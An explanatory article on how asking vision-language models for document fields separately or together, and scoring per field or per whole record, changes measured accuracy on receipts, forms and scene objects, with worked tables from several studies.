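# Asking Vision-Language Models One Question or Several per Prompt: Effects on Measured Accuracy, and Scoring That Requires Every Field to Be Correct

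## Reading fields from an image: two ways to ask and two ways to score

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and, in business, copy specific information from documents, such as the total on a receipt or the sender of a letter. Each piece of information requested about an image is a field, and all the fields requested about one image or document make up a record. These terms come from forms and databases, but they also apply to photographs. For a street scene, the fields might be the colour of a car and the name on a shop sign.

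Someone who wants five fields from a receipt can send the model five prompts, each with the image and one question, or a single prompt that asks for all five. The model's measured accuracy can differ between the two. It also depends on whether the evaluator gives credit for each correct field or only for records in which every field is correct. On the receipt below, these two choices move the score from 0% to 100%.

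### A receipt with five amounts

The receipt comes from *CORD*, a dataset of thousands of Indonesian receipts that Park and colleagues published in 2019. A matching entry in Hugging Face's *cord parse*, an online copy of the dataset's labels, shows a bill for one dish, "BASO BIHUN", at 43.636 rupiah (the dot marks thousands). Tax of 4.364 brings the total to 48.000. The customer paid 50.000 in cash and got 2.000 back. The five amounts are consistent, since the subtotal plus tax equals the total, and the cash minus the total equals the change.

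Loem and Hosaka (2025), in *Joint Extraction Matters*, a comparison of the two ways of asking, print what a VLM answered for this receipt.

| Field | On the receipt | One prompt per field | One prompt for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtotal | 43.636 | 43.636 | 43.636 |
| Tax | 4.364 | 4.364 | 4.364 |
| Total | 48.000 | 43.636 | 48.000 |
| Cash | 50.000 | 43.636 | 50.000 |
| Change | 2.000 | 2.00 | 2.000 |

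With one question per prompt, the model gave the correct subtotal but repeated it as the answer for the total and the cash. It answered all five questions correctly when they were in one prompt.

The separate answer for the change field is missing a zero. Loem and Hosaka had a person compare each answer with the label and allow for differences in format, so this answer counts as correct, bringing the total to three fields out of five. A program that required identical digits would have accepted only two. Every separate answer also ended in a stray full stop (left out of the table), so a program that compared raw strings would have rejected all five.

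There are two possible explanations for the figure 43.636, though both are guesses. It may have been the easiest amount to pick up because it is probably printed more than once, as the labels list it as the unit price, the line price and the subtotal. The wording of the prompt may also matter, since asking for both a subtotal and a total hints that the two differ, unlike asking for the total alone.

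### From image to answer

Both ways of asking use the same photograph of the receipt, but the text around it differs. Following the model's run from start to finish helps show how that text can affect an answer.

A language model works on tokens. A text token is a word or a piece of a word, and an image token is a list of numbers that represents a small part of the image. *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a chain of three components. A vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An adapter converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words, and in some designs it merges several patches into one token. The language model then takes the image and text tokens as one sequence.

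The image makes up most of that sequence. A 336 × 336 pixel image divided into 14 × 14 pixel patches yields 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and Zhang and colleagues give a typical range of about 576 to more than 4,000 image tokens. A request for the tax adds perhaps a dozen text tokens, so separate and joint prompts for the receipt are nearly the same length.

Inside the language model, the sequence passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a state, which is again a list of numbers, and attention updates this state with information from other tokens. The model computes a weight for each token it may draw on, then mixes in their contents in proportion to the weights. In the models discussed here, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the typical order as general instructions, then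 the image, then the question. The question's tokens can therefore draw on the image, but the image tokens come too early to draw on the question, so their states are the same whatever the user asks.

(Some VLMs keep the image outside the sequence and give the text tokens a separate channel to it, called cross-attention, as *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Questions and answers still form a left-to-right sequence in those models, so the points below about text apply to them as well.)

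Once the image tokens are ready, the model runs in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in a single parallel pass and stores intermediate results for every token. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the store until it emits an end marker or hits a length limit (*Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, 2026). Decoding reads the stored results and does not recompute them (*Visual Cache Reuse for Efficient Multimodal Inference*, 2026). The model therefore cannot change an amount it has already written and can only add text after it.

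Zhang and colleagues put the process in a formula. If C is the whole prompt, image included, and the answer Y consists of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, then

p(Y | C) = p(y₁ | C) × p(y₂ | C, y₁) × p(y₃ | C, y₁, y₂) × …

Each answer token y depends on the entire prompt C and on every answer token before it. Joint querying adds more questions to C and puts the answers to earlier questions among the tokens that come before a later answer.

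Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Read Together, Answer Apart*, set out the order of a joint prompt and its output, which for the receipt would be:

image, instruction, question 1 (subtotal), …, question 5 (change), answer 1, …, answer 5

During prefill, the tokens of question 3, which asks for the total, can draw on the image and the earlier questions about subtotal and tax, but not on the later ones about cash and change. This restriction no longer applies during decoding, because all five questions are in the store by the time the model writes its first answer. Even the answer about the subtotal can therefore draw on the question about the change. The model gives the change last, after it has written the other four amounts, so it can subtract using the 50.000 and 48.000 already in the text. A mistake in an early answer also stays in the sequence, and later answers can draw on it.

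Under separate querying, the sequence for the change is much shorter, with only the image, the instruction, one question and one answer. The image still contains all the printed amounts, but the other four questions and their answers are missing. Guo and colleagues point out that extra questions leave the image tokens unchanged. Any effect of joint querying therefore has to come from how question and answer tokens use the image and one another.

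### From labelling words to asking questions

Older extraction systems did not face this choice because they did not take questions as input. *Enhancing Large Multimodal Models in Key Information Extraction via Scene-Aware Document Synthesis* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the early ones as two-stage pipelines, in which optical character recognition (OCR) software turned the page into text and a second model labelled the words.

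Much of the meaning of a receipt or form depends on its layout, which plain text loses. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *LayoutLM*, therefore gave the model each word together with the coordinates of its box on the page. They reasoned that the value for a caption such as "Passport ID:" is usually to the right of the caption or below it. After training on labelled receipts or forms, LayoutLM tags each token as the beginning, inside or end of a field, as a complete field by itself, or as outside any field.

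A tagger of this kind processes the whole page at once, so it extracts all the fields together. It gives each printed word one tag, so although it may pick the wrong word for the cash field, it cannot use the same printed 43.636 as subtotal, total and cash, as the VLM in the example may have done. However, errors in the OCR text carried over into the extracted fields, and a new kind of field generally required new training.

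*ICL-D3IE* (2023) belongs to a transitional stage in which the prompt is now a plain-English question but the task is still labelling document text. Its method gives a general text model the OCR words with their coordinates, adds a few worked examples, and asks, "What are the labels for these texts?"

VLMs made the separate OCR step unnecessary. The model takes the image directly, and users can request a different field by changing the prompt. Loem and Hosaka observe that most such work has asked for one field per query. Their separate prompts follow the pattern "Given the following image of a receipt, extract the Subtotal." Their joint prompt keeps the same opening and lists several field names at the end.

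Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIKIE-BENCH*, a benchmark for document extraction, write the two procedures as formulas. For separate querying,

y_f = M(x, q(f))

where M is the model, x the document image and q(f) the question about field f. The evaluator runs this once for every field and collects the values into a record. For joint querying,

y = M(x, s)

where s is a schema, meaning a list of the wanted fields and the relations among them, and y is the whole record from one run. The relations are what the field-by-field version leaves out. Nothing in q(total) indicates that a tax field exists.

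Separate querying uses one prompt per field, each containing the image and only that field's question, while joint querying asks for several fields in one prompt. The companion fields are the other fields in the same prompt as the one being scored. For the total on the receipt, they are subtotal, tax, cash and change. A prompt that asks only for the total and the change is also joint, with one companion field. Because "joint" covers many prompts, evaluators have to say which one they used.

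According to Ji and colleagues, OCRBench asks a separate question for each field of a receipt, while CC-OCR gives the model a list of fields and expects all the values in one response. Joint prompts seem to be more common in practice. Guo and colleagues write that practitioners commonly put all their questions about an image into one prompt. Presumably this is partly to save computation, since five separate prompts mean processing the image five times unless the software reuses the stored results. A benchmark that asks field by field may therefore be testing a procedure that many users do not follow.

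### Two scores for the same answers

Once the answers are in, the evaluator still has to turn them into a number. Field accuracy is the share of fields answered correctly, each scored alone. All-correct accuracy is the share of records in which every field is correct; Loem and Hosaka call it document-level accuracy. For the example receipt, which is one record of five fields, the results are:

| Way of asking | Field accuracy | All-correct accuracy |
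|---|---|---|
| Separate | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Joint | 5 of 5 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

The right score depends on how the output will be used. A tax office that wants the tax from ten thousand receipts needs field accuracy, broken down by field, because it has little reason to care whether the model misread the cash. All-correct accuracy is a better fit for a bookkeeping system that posts whole receipts without human review, since one wrong amount spoils the entry. However, it gives the same zero to a record with one wrong field as to a record with five. Over many records, the gap between the two scores depends on how many fields a record has and on whether the errors fall in the same records.

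The strict score also catches inconsistencies between fields, which field-by-field scoring misses. With separate querying, the evaluator assembles the record from five runs, none of which had access to the others' results, so nothing keeps the amounts consistent. Together, the separate answers describe a bill on which the tax adds nothing to the total and a customer who pays the exact amount gets change. The problem is obvious in the whole record, but a grader who checks each field alone only marks two errors.

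An evaluator who had used only separate prompts and the strict score would have given the model a zero and naturally concluded that it cannot extract the amounts from this receipt. Yet the same model returned all five amounts from the same image when one prompt asked for them together. Loem and Hosaka picked this receipt to illustrate a contrast, so it doesn't show how often such a reversal happens, or whether asking for fields together can also turn right answers into wrong ones. It does raise the question of whether, in any test of this kind, the way of asking changes what the test measures and the way of scoring changes the evaluator's conclusion.

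## Receipts and forms: when asking for fields together raises accuracy

The receipt with five amounts comes from a study of several hundred documents, in which joint querying had the higher all-correct accuracy on every dataset. Loem and Hosaka, of the company Sansan, tried both ways of asking on three VLMs from 2024: Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and GPT-4o. (2B and 11B are sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.) Some of the gains are large, but they depend heavily on the model and on which fields share the prompt, and part of the improvement may come from arithmetic rather than better reading.

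### Three models on receipts and forms

The documents came from three public datasets. CORDv2, a release of the CORD receipts, has a test set of 100 images, and the fields were mostly amounts of money, plus a count of items. SROIE supplied another 347 receipts. FUNSD is a collection of forms, and Loem and Hosaka used a version with 149 question-answer pairs about senders, receivers, titles, dates, addresses, and telephone and fax numbers. Their main prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no worked examples.

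Joint querying raised all-correct accuracy for every model on both CORDv2 and FUNSD:

| Model | CORDv2, separate | CORDv2, joint | FUNSD, separate | FUNSD, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 77% | 83% | 57% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 40% | 71% | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 98% | 79% | 97% |

No model gained more than two points on SROIE, where the fields (company name, address, date and total) are hard to mistake for one another.

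There are no error bars in the study, so it helps to work out a rough one. With 100 receipts and scores in the middle of the range, the difference between two independent runs has a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. Llama's gain of 31 points on CORDv2 is well outside that. Qwen's 6 points are not, and GPT-4o's gain amounts to two receipts. (Both ways of asking used the same receipts, so a paired comparison would be more precise. It would need the number of answers that changed in each direction, which Loem and Hosaka do not report.)

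For CORDv2 they also give field accuracy, though only for the two smaller models:

| Field | Llama, separate | Llama, joint | Qwen, separate | Qwen, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtotal | 69% | 72% | 92% | 93% |
| Service charge | 83% | 92% | 67% | 75% |
| Tax | 65% | 79% | 79% | 89% |
| Total | 74% | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| Cash | 67% | 93% | 87% | 92% |
| Change | 89% | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Credit card | 93% | 93% | 87% | 88% |
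| Quantity | 60% | 81% | 76% | 96% |

Llama improved mainly on cash, quantity and tax, while subtotal and total hardly changed. A second printed example shows the kind of mistake that went away. The receipt lists a service charge of 100,950 and a tax of 144,695. The model gave 100,950 for both when asked one question per prompt, but gave the correct amount for each when asked for all the fields in one prompt.

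The number of receipts behind each row is not given, and it cannot be 100 for every row. Qwen's all-correct accuracy under separate querying (77%) is higher than its accuracy on the service charge (67%), which is possible only if many receipts have no service charge. Every service-charge score in the study matches a multiple of 1/12 after rounding, which suggests that only twelve receipts had a service charge. If so, each model's gain of 8 or 9 points comes from one more receipt answered correctly.

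There is also some doubt about how the answers were graded. The English paper describes the hand grading mentioned earlier, but *視覚的質問応答による文書情報抽出における同時多項目推論* (Loem and Hosaka, 2025), a Japanese paper with the same CORDv2 scores, describes a mostly automatic procedure. The prompts request JSON, a structured text format. A program extracts the value, strips currency signs and commas, and requires an exact match. The authors check an answer by hand only when the extraction fails. The grading method can affect whether an answer like 2.00 for 2.000 counts as correct.

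In the Japanese paper, the joint prompt named every field that was labeled on the given receipt. The prompt therefore indicated that the receipt had, say, both a service charge and a tax, which a user who hadn't read it would not know. Part of the gain may come from this information, which the evaluator supplied. A fairer test of business use would ask for the same list of fields on every receipt and allow blanks.

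Loem and Hosaka next examined how the gap changes with the number of fields by grouping the development and test receipts by their number of labelled fields, from two to six. Joint querying was more accurate at every count, and separate querying lost accuracy faster as the count rose. They attributed this to errors accumulating over independent queries. That is plausible, but the groups contain different receipts, and a receipt with six labelled fields is probably longer and more crowded than one with two. Asking for two, four and then six fields of the same receipts would have removed this difference.

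They also tried four-shot prompts, which show the model four labelled examples, picked at random from the training set, before the question. Joint querying still had higher all-correct accuracy, with 64% against 45% for Llama and 89% against 69% for Qwen. But the examples reduced Llama's accuracy on tax from 65% to 16% under separate querying and from 79% to 29% under joint querying. For Qwen, they lowered the all-correct score for separate querying and raised it for joint querying, so the gap grew from 6 points to 20. The benefit of joint querying can evidently change with the prompt, even for the same model and dataset.

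### Which companion fields help

If asking for fields together helps because the fields constrain one another, it should matter which fields are grouped. Loem and Hosaka tested this by asking for the same field with two related fields and then with two unrelated ones.

To decide what counts as related, they used the labels of the CORDv2 training receipts, without any VLM. For a target field x and two companions y and z, they fitted a linear regression

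x = c₁y + c₂z + b

which finds the constants c₁, c₂ and b that predict x best across the receipts. They then measured the quality of the prediction with R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x̂ is the regression's prediction for a receipt and x̄ is the average of x over all receipts. An R² of 1 means the companions predict the target exactly, and an R² of 0 means they do no better than always guessing the average. Tax is easy to predict because, on a receipt without a service charge or discount, it is the total minus the subtotal, so c₁ = −1 for the subtotal, c₂ = 1 for the total and b = 0. Loem and Hosaka called companions strongly related at an R² of 0.9 or more and unrelated at 0.1 or less.

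They then gave the models prompts for three fields at a time and scored only the target:

| Target | Companion fields | R² | Llama, separate → joint | Qwen, separate → joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Subtotal, total | 0.99 | 60% → 80% | 69% → 80% |
| Tax | Change, menu types | 0.05 | 60% → 59% | 69% → 68% |
| Cash | Total, change | 0.95 | 72% → 81% | 71% → 86% |
| Cash | Change, menu types | 0.02 | 72% → 69% | 71% → 60% |
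| Change | Total, cash | 0.98 | 84% → 90% | 83% → 92% |
| Change | Subtotal, tax | 0.04 | 84% → 82% | 83% → 84% |

This is the best-designed part of the study because the two joint prompts for each target have the same number of questions, so neither prompt length nor the presence of a list can explain why only one of them helps. Related companions raised accuracy in all six comparisons. Unrelated companions left it roughly unchanged, except that Qwen's accuracy on cash fell by 11 points. That drop is within the rough margin given above for 100 cases, but it is weak evidence that a badly chosen companion can lower accuracy.

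The test gives weaker evidence about why accuracy rose. R² describes the numbers on the receipts, not how a model uses them. A model can calculate the tax from the total and subtotal, but their names may also help it tell similar amounts apart. The comparison with menu types cannot separate these explanations, because menu types are neither useful for the calculation nor easy to confuse with tax. The last row of the table is more informative because subtotal and tax are amounts of money, like the change, but do not determine it. Adding them made almost no difference, so naming just any other amount is apparently not enough. However, models may confuse change with cash and total in particular, in which case only those names would help.

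The baselines are also inconsistent. Qwen's accuracy on cash under separate querying is 71% here but 87% in the earlier table. This 16-point gap is larger than any gain in the table except Llama's 20 points on tax. The dependence test probably used a different set of receipts, but Loem and Hosaka do not say which.

### Reading a value or computing it

Some of Llama's joint answers include arithmetic steps. For one receipt, it subtracted a total of 80,500 from a cash payment of 100,000 and gave the change as 19,500. For another, it multiplied "a total amount of 51,300" by a tax rate of 10% to get a tax of 5,130. That is correct only if the 51,300 excludes tax. If it includes tax, the tax is 51,300 × 10/110, or about 4,664. Loem and Hosaka do not print the label for this receipt, so readers can't tell whether 5,130 is correct.

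These outputs suggest a different explanation for the gain. Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, and a joint prompt may have led Llama to write more before answering. Loem and Hosaka did not run the control that would test this, a separate prompt that asks for one field and tells the model to work step by step.

Arithmetic doesn't explain all of the gains, however. On FUNSD, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79% to 97%, though a fax number can't be calculated from a telephone number, or a receiver from a sender. Loem and Hosaka don't report which fields improved because the field names in FUNSD are inconsistent. On CORDv2, both models gained about 20 points on quantity, which does not follow from the amounts of money. It seems more likely that the models confused quantity with the count of menu items, another field in the study, and that seeing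 both names cleared this up.

The receipt with the service charge also provides a small check on whether the model read the tax or calculated it. The subtotal is 1,346,000 and the printed total is 1,591,600. The subtotal, service charge and tax add up to 1,591,645, which is 45 more than the printed total, presumably because the restaurant rounded the bill down. Subtracting the subtotal and service charge from the printed total would have given a tax of 144,650, but the joint answer was 144,695, exactly as printed. This rules out subtraction, the simplest shortcut, but doesn't prove that the model read the tax, since it could have taken 10% of the subtotal plus service charge.

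Whether a model reads a value or computes it matters because people extract fields from documents partly to find mistakes. If a cashier entered the wrong tax, an auditor needs the amount printed on the receipt. A model that instead calculates the correct tax returns a record that adds up, which hides the mistake. CORDv2 cannot reveal this behaviour on receipts that add up, because the computed and printed values are the same and earn the same credit. Testing for it requires documents with errors.

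Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, built such a test by assembling digits from real handwriting into false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533, where the correct product is 333. A faithful transcription keeps the 5, but a model may also turn it into a 3 through poor reading. To estimate how often this would happen, they counted which digits each model mistook for which others in images where a triangle replaced the operator, so that there was no arithmetic to rely on. From these counts they calculated how many misreadings should produce the correct equation by chance.

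Nine of ten open models wrote the correct equation far more often than expected from their ordinary misreadings, typically about ten times as often. Newer commercial models do this too. On 300 false equations, each read three times, GPT-6 Luna wrote the correct equation in 31 readings, compared with 4 expected from its ordinary misreadings, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11, compared with 1.6 expected. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 10, compared with 2.9 expected, which is too few to tell whether it has the same tendency. These errors occur in only about 1% to 8% of readings of false equations, but they are especially hard to catch because the output looks right.

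The most direct evidence on joint querying comes from Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, who asked different questions about the same images. They placed the same handwritten digit in two equations, one that it made true and one that it made false. A particular other digit would have made the second equation true. When the models transcribed the whole equation, they wrote that other digit more often for the false equation than for the true one, by 2 to 29 points depending on the model. When the prompt asked only for the digit in that position, the difference was at most 4 points. In a further run, a single prompt asked for the digit first and then the equation. In almost 14% of its replies to false equations, one model reported the digit as written but then put the arithmetically correct digit in the equation.

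Asking for one digit is like querying fields separately, and asking for the whole equation is like querying them jointly. The comparison is loose, since transcribing an equation is not the same as filling in named fields. Still, when a document contains an error, a prompt that brings related numbers together may well lower accuracy for the same reason that it raises accuracy on a correct document. Removing the context does not solve the problem. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama cut out each symbol and had the models read it alone, six of the ten no longer changed digits clearly more often than chance would predict, but the share of true equations they transcribed exactly fell by 24 to 85 points.

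Models behave similarly on receipts. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, tested models on 2,000 images of receipts and tickets, asking for 19 fields in one prompt. They report that models, Gemini-3-Pro in particular, occasionally altered an item's price or made up a tax line so that the items would add up to the total. When no total was visible, the models sometimes added up the items themselves and got the sum wrong. They do not say how often any of this happened, and they did not ask for the fields in separate prompts for comparison.

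Models differ greatly in how often they replace what is on the page with something more plausible. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, scrambled the inner letters of some words in printed English pages and had models extract the text, without telling them how to treat misspelled words. Gemini-3-Flash restored none of the scrambled words, while Qwen3.5-4B restored 27% and olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents, restored 59%. The test used words rather than amounts, but differences this large make it risky to assume that a finding about one VLM's faithfulness applies to another.

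Some developers address the problem in the prompt. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives an extraction prompt that lists the wanted fields and adds, "Keep the values exactly as shown." In Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's tests, a similar instruction to copy the equation even if it was wrong reduced unwanted corrections in all ten open models, but six still made clearly more than chance would explain. Loem and Hosaka's prompts only said "extract", which doesn't make clear whether a calculated tax is an acceptable answer.

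### Text documents and newer models

Evidence from text documents is less favourable to joint querying. In *RegExtract*, Circi, Lionti and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in 14 fields from 20 US state documents on PFAS, a class of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Six fields describe the document, such as its title, date and status, and eight describe each regulation in it, such as the products it covers. With GPT-4o, they compared one prompt for all 14 fields with two prompts, one for the document fields and one for the regulation fields. They did this with the full text and with two shortened versions. The scores below are for the values of the regulation fields, on a scale from 0 to 1.

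| Text given to GPT-4o | All fields in one prompt | Regulation fields in their own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full document | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Passages chosen by similarity search | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Passages chosen by a language model | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The winner changes with the input, and the differences are too small to mean much with 20 documents. The averages also leave out documents for which the output was unusable. There were four of those in each run with split prompts but at most two with a single prompt, so the two columns do not cover quite the same documents. Circi and colleagues tried one prompt per field as well, though only for the six document fields. It did better on some of them, such as status, and had no clear advantage overall. (They use "joint extraction" for something else, namely asking for a value together with the passage that supports it.)

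The R² test would roughly predict a mixed result. The date of a bill does not determine its status, and its title is not easy to confuse with the state that issued it. Knowing one of these fields does little to help a model identify another, so asking for them together offers little opportunity to raise accuracy.

In the closest comparison on business documents, asking field by field scored much higher than a plain joint prompt. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, converted 2,400 synthetic Spanish invoices to text and extracted the fields with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of existing values that the model found. For Gemini, a single prompt for all the fields scored 78%, and 83 separate calls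 per invoice scored 95%. Adding three example invoices to the single prompt raised its score to 98%. The corresponding scores for Mistral-small were 83%, 95% and 96%.

This result contradicts Loem and Hosaka less than it seems to. Each of the 83 prompts included instructions tailored to its field, which Gómez and Sánchez had developed on two of the six invoice layouts. The plain joint prompt had only short field descriptions, so the 17-point advantage may come from the instructions rather than from asking for each field separately. The study does show that better wording or a few examples can matter more than the choice between one prompt and many.

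As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the receipt experiment on current VLMs with the same wording in both arms. Newer work on documents often uses only joint prompts. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on bank checks with a single prompt for all four fields, so it cannot show how separate prompts would have changed the results. A repeat on CORDv2 may have little room to show a gain, because GPT-4o already got 96% of records fully correct with separate prompts. FUNSD, where the same model gained 18 points, would be a better test. Guo and colleagues tested questions asked together in 2026, but on scenes, where the answer to one question rarely determines the answer to another.

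## Several objects in one scene: when asking together lowers accuracy

*Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) made the first systematic comparison of asking about objects together and separately on photographs of everyday scenes. Models named five objects in an image, using either one prompt for all five or a separate prompt for each. Most models got fewer objects right with one prompt, but GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, did not.

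The paper's opening example is a kitchen photograph. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, could tell that a whisk was to the left of a knife when the question mentioned a whisk. When the prompt asked it to name several objects at once, it reported a "fork" instead, perhaps because knives and forks often appear together. The comparison isn't quite fair, since one of the questions contains the right word. A proper test would leave the answer out of every prompt and change only how many objects the prompt asks about.

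### Five boxes, fifty classes and four ways of asking

Chen and colleagues built their benchmark, ROPE (Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation), from images in COCO and ADE20K, two public collections with labels for individual objects. They drew numbered red boxes around five objects in each image. The boxes make clear which object a question refers to, whereas "the apple" would be ambiguous in a picture with four apples. The prompt lists 50 possible classes, so random guessing would score 2%.

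Each boxed object counts as one field. In most of this literature, a hallucination is an object that a model reports but that isn't in the image. But ROPE counts any wrong class as a hallucination, so its score is ordinary field accuracy.

There were four ways of asking. The scores below are for LLaVA-13B, an open model, on images with a random mix of classes.

| Way of asking | What the model has when it names object 3 | Accuracy |
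|---|---|---|
| Joint | A prompt for all five objects and its own output so far | 27.56% |
| Joint, forced template ("student forcing") | The same, except that the evaluator writes the labels and the model fills in only the classes | 27.41% |
| Joint, correct earlier answers supplied ("teacher forcing") | The template with the right classes for objects 1 and 2 | 35.65% |
| Separate | A prompt for object 3 alone | 42.66% |

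The forced template shows whether a model loses points by garbling the format rather than by misjudging the objects. It made no difference for LLaVA-13B, so the 15-point gap between joint and separate querying is not a formatting problem. Supplying the correct earlier answers keeps the model's own mistakes from affecting later answers, and this closed about half the gap. Some of that recovery may be spurious, because objects in a mixed image sometimes share a class, and a correct earlier answer then gives away the next one.

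The results for individual objects show that earlier answers can't explain the whole loss. LLaVA-13B has not yet written any answers when it names the first object, but its accuracy on that object was 11 points lower under joint querying (29.77% against 40.94%). The request for five objects must have lowered accuracy by itself, unless small differences in wording between the two prompts did. The smaller LLaVA-7B scored 34.99% on the first object with either prompt and lost accuracy only from the second object on, so the loss seems to have more than one cause even within one model family.

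### Which models lost accuracy

Chen and colleagues split their images by whether they came from the datasets' training portions ("seen") or not ("unseen"), since the models may have trained on the former. These are the scores on mixed images:

| Model | Seen, joint | Seen, separate | Unseen, joint | Unseen, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 31.29% | 35.32% | 30.56% | 34.88% |
| LLaVA-13B | 31.54% | 43.13% | 27.56% | 42.66% |
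| LLaVA-34B | 39.95% | 55.05% | 29.30% | 51.71% |
| MiniCPM-V | 34.75% | 27.42% | 32.96% | 25.56% |
| GPT-4V | 53.80% | 55.89% | 45.46% | 47.34% |
| GPT-4o | 71.27% | 60.77% | 63.27% | 63.45% |

The paper's main finding is that VLMs hallucinate more when they are asked about several objects at once than when they are asked about one. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, did not follow this pattern. It scored more than 10 points higher with joint querying on seen images and about the same on unseen ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this exception and two others, the open models MiniCPM-V and CogVLM-2, but they state the finding without qualification in their abstract.

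GPT-4o's advantage from joint questions did not depend on the objects sharing a class either. On seen images where all five objects were different, it scored 66.03% when asked about them together and 54.31% when asked about them separately. It is unclear why the advantage nearly vanished on unseen images.

The LLaVA models became more accurate with size when asked about each object separately, but on unseen images the gap between separate and joint querying also grew, from 4 points for the 7B model to 22 for the 34B model. Some of the lowest scores do not measure vision. Yi-VL-6B got 0.14% of unseen mixed objects right with separate prompts, far below the guessing rate, probably because it could not follow the instructions.

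Chen and colleagues also conclude that a more varied set of objects causes more hallucinations. When LLaVA-13B was asked about five objects together in unseen images, its accuracy fell from 63.10% when all five shared a class to 8.37% when all five differed. But its accuracy also fell when it was asked about one object per prompt, from 71.92% to 23.41%. Most of the 55-point drop therefore comes from the images, which may contain harder objects. Joint querying accounts for the increase in the gap between the two ways of asking, from 9 points to 15.

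The other fields in a prompt help less here than they do on receipts, because the class of one object is only a weak hint about the class of the next. A model that relies too heavily on such hints will mislabel some objects, for example by calling a whisk a fork.

### Copying the earlier answers

On unseen images whose five objects shared a class, LLaVA-7B scored 90.33% when given correct earlier answers, but only 64.41% with separate prompts. The higher score seemed suspiciously high, and Chen and colleagues considered three explanations. The supplied answers might serve as examples that improve recognition in general, they might help the model recognise only the class they name, or the model might simply be repeating them.

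To tell these apart, they used images in which the first four objects belong to one class and the last to another (AAAAB). If the examples improve recognition in general, accuracy on the fifth object should be higher than with a separate prompt. If they help only with class A, accuracy should be about the same. If the model repeats its earlier answers, accuracy should be lower.

LLaVA-7B's results on the 334 unseen images of this kind are as follows:

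| Object | Separate | Joint, model's own earlier answers | Joint, correct earlier answers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (class A) | 53.89% | 55.39% | 55.39% |
| 2 (class A) | 50.30% | 56.89% | 79.34% |
| 3 (class A) | 51.20% | 57.19% | 99.70% |
| 4 (class A) | 57.19% | 56.89% | 100.00% |
| 5 (class B) | 23.35% | 13.17% | 0.00% |

(Both joint columns use the forced template.)

After two correct answers of "A", the model was almost always right when the next object was an A and always wrong when it was a B. Nearly all the wrong answers in this test were A. A model that had learned to recognise A from the examples should also notice when an object is not an A, so only the third explanation fits.

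Class B is harder to begin with, perhaps because four objects of another class dominate the picture, so accuracy on B should be compared with the 23.35% under separate querying. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order to BAAAA, accuracy on B was 19.16%, within the margin of error of the separate score for a sample this size. The model could therefore recognise B about as well in a prompt that asked for five objects as in a separate query, as long as it had not already written four As.

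The drop to zero happened only when the evaluator filled in the earlier answers, which users don't normally do. When the LLaVA models worked from their own answers, accuracy on the fifth object still fell by roughly half, from 23.35% to 13.17% for the 7B model, from 21.29% to 10.48% for the 13B and from 34.73% to 18.71% for the 34B. MiniCPM-V didn't copy earlier answers like this. It got 17.96% of the fifth objects right with separate prompts and 17.66% after four correct answers of another class.

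Copying also makes scores on same-class images hard to interpret. A model that names the first object and repeats that label for the other four will be as accurate on the fifth object as on the first. LLaVA-7B's scores for the five positions on such images, working from its own answers, were 67.14%, 67.96%, 68.57%, 68.57% and 68.57%. Its average was higher under joint querying than under separate querying, but this could come from recognising one object and repeating the label rather than from better vision. Repeating the label is reasonable for a bowl of oranges, but LLaVA also repeated it when the picture showed something else. Only a test with an odd one out could reveal that error.

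Text models can also make mistakes because of their own earlier output. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes conversations in which a detail the model invented early on led to a wrong final answer. On maths problems that users revealed piece by piece, accuracy partly recovered when the researchers removed the model's earlier replies.

The questions themselves can have a similar effect. *JevBench* (2026) tests OpenThai-SystemOne, a decision model that reads all the questions in a request as one sequence. When the order of the questions was reversed, its answers stayed the same in only 13% of tests. It also often answered a repeated question differently the second time.

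### Several problems per prompt in text models

Researchers had put several questions in one prompt before ROPE, mainly to save money. Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, gave OpenAI's Codex model groups of unrelated questions from ten datasets covering common sense, arithmetic and language understanding. Compared with asking one question per prompt, accuracy rose on four datasets, by up to 3.0 points, and fell on six, by up to 4.0 points. These figures somewhat overstate how well grouping works, because they use the group size that worked best for each dataset. Accuracy usually fell as the groups grew, and it dropped markedly at six questions on four of the five datasets where Cheng and colleagues examined the effect of group size.

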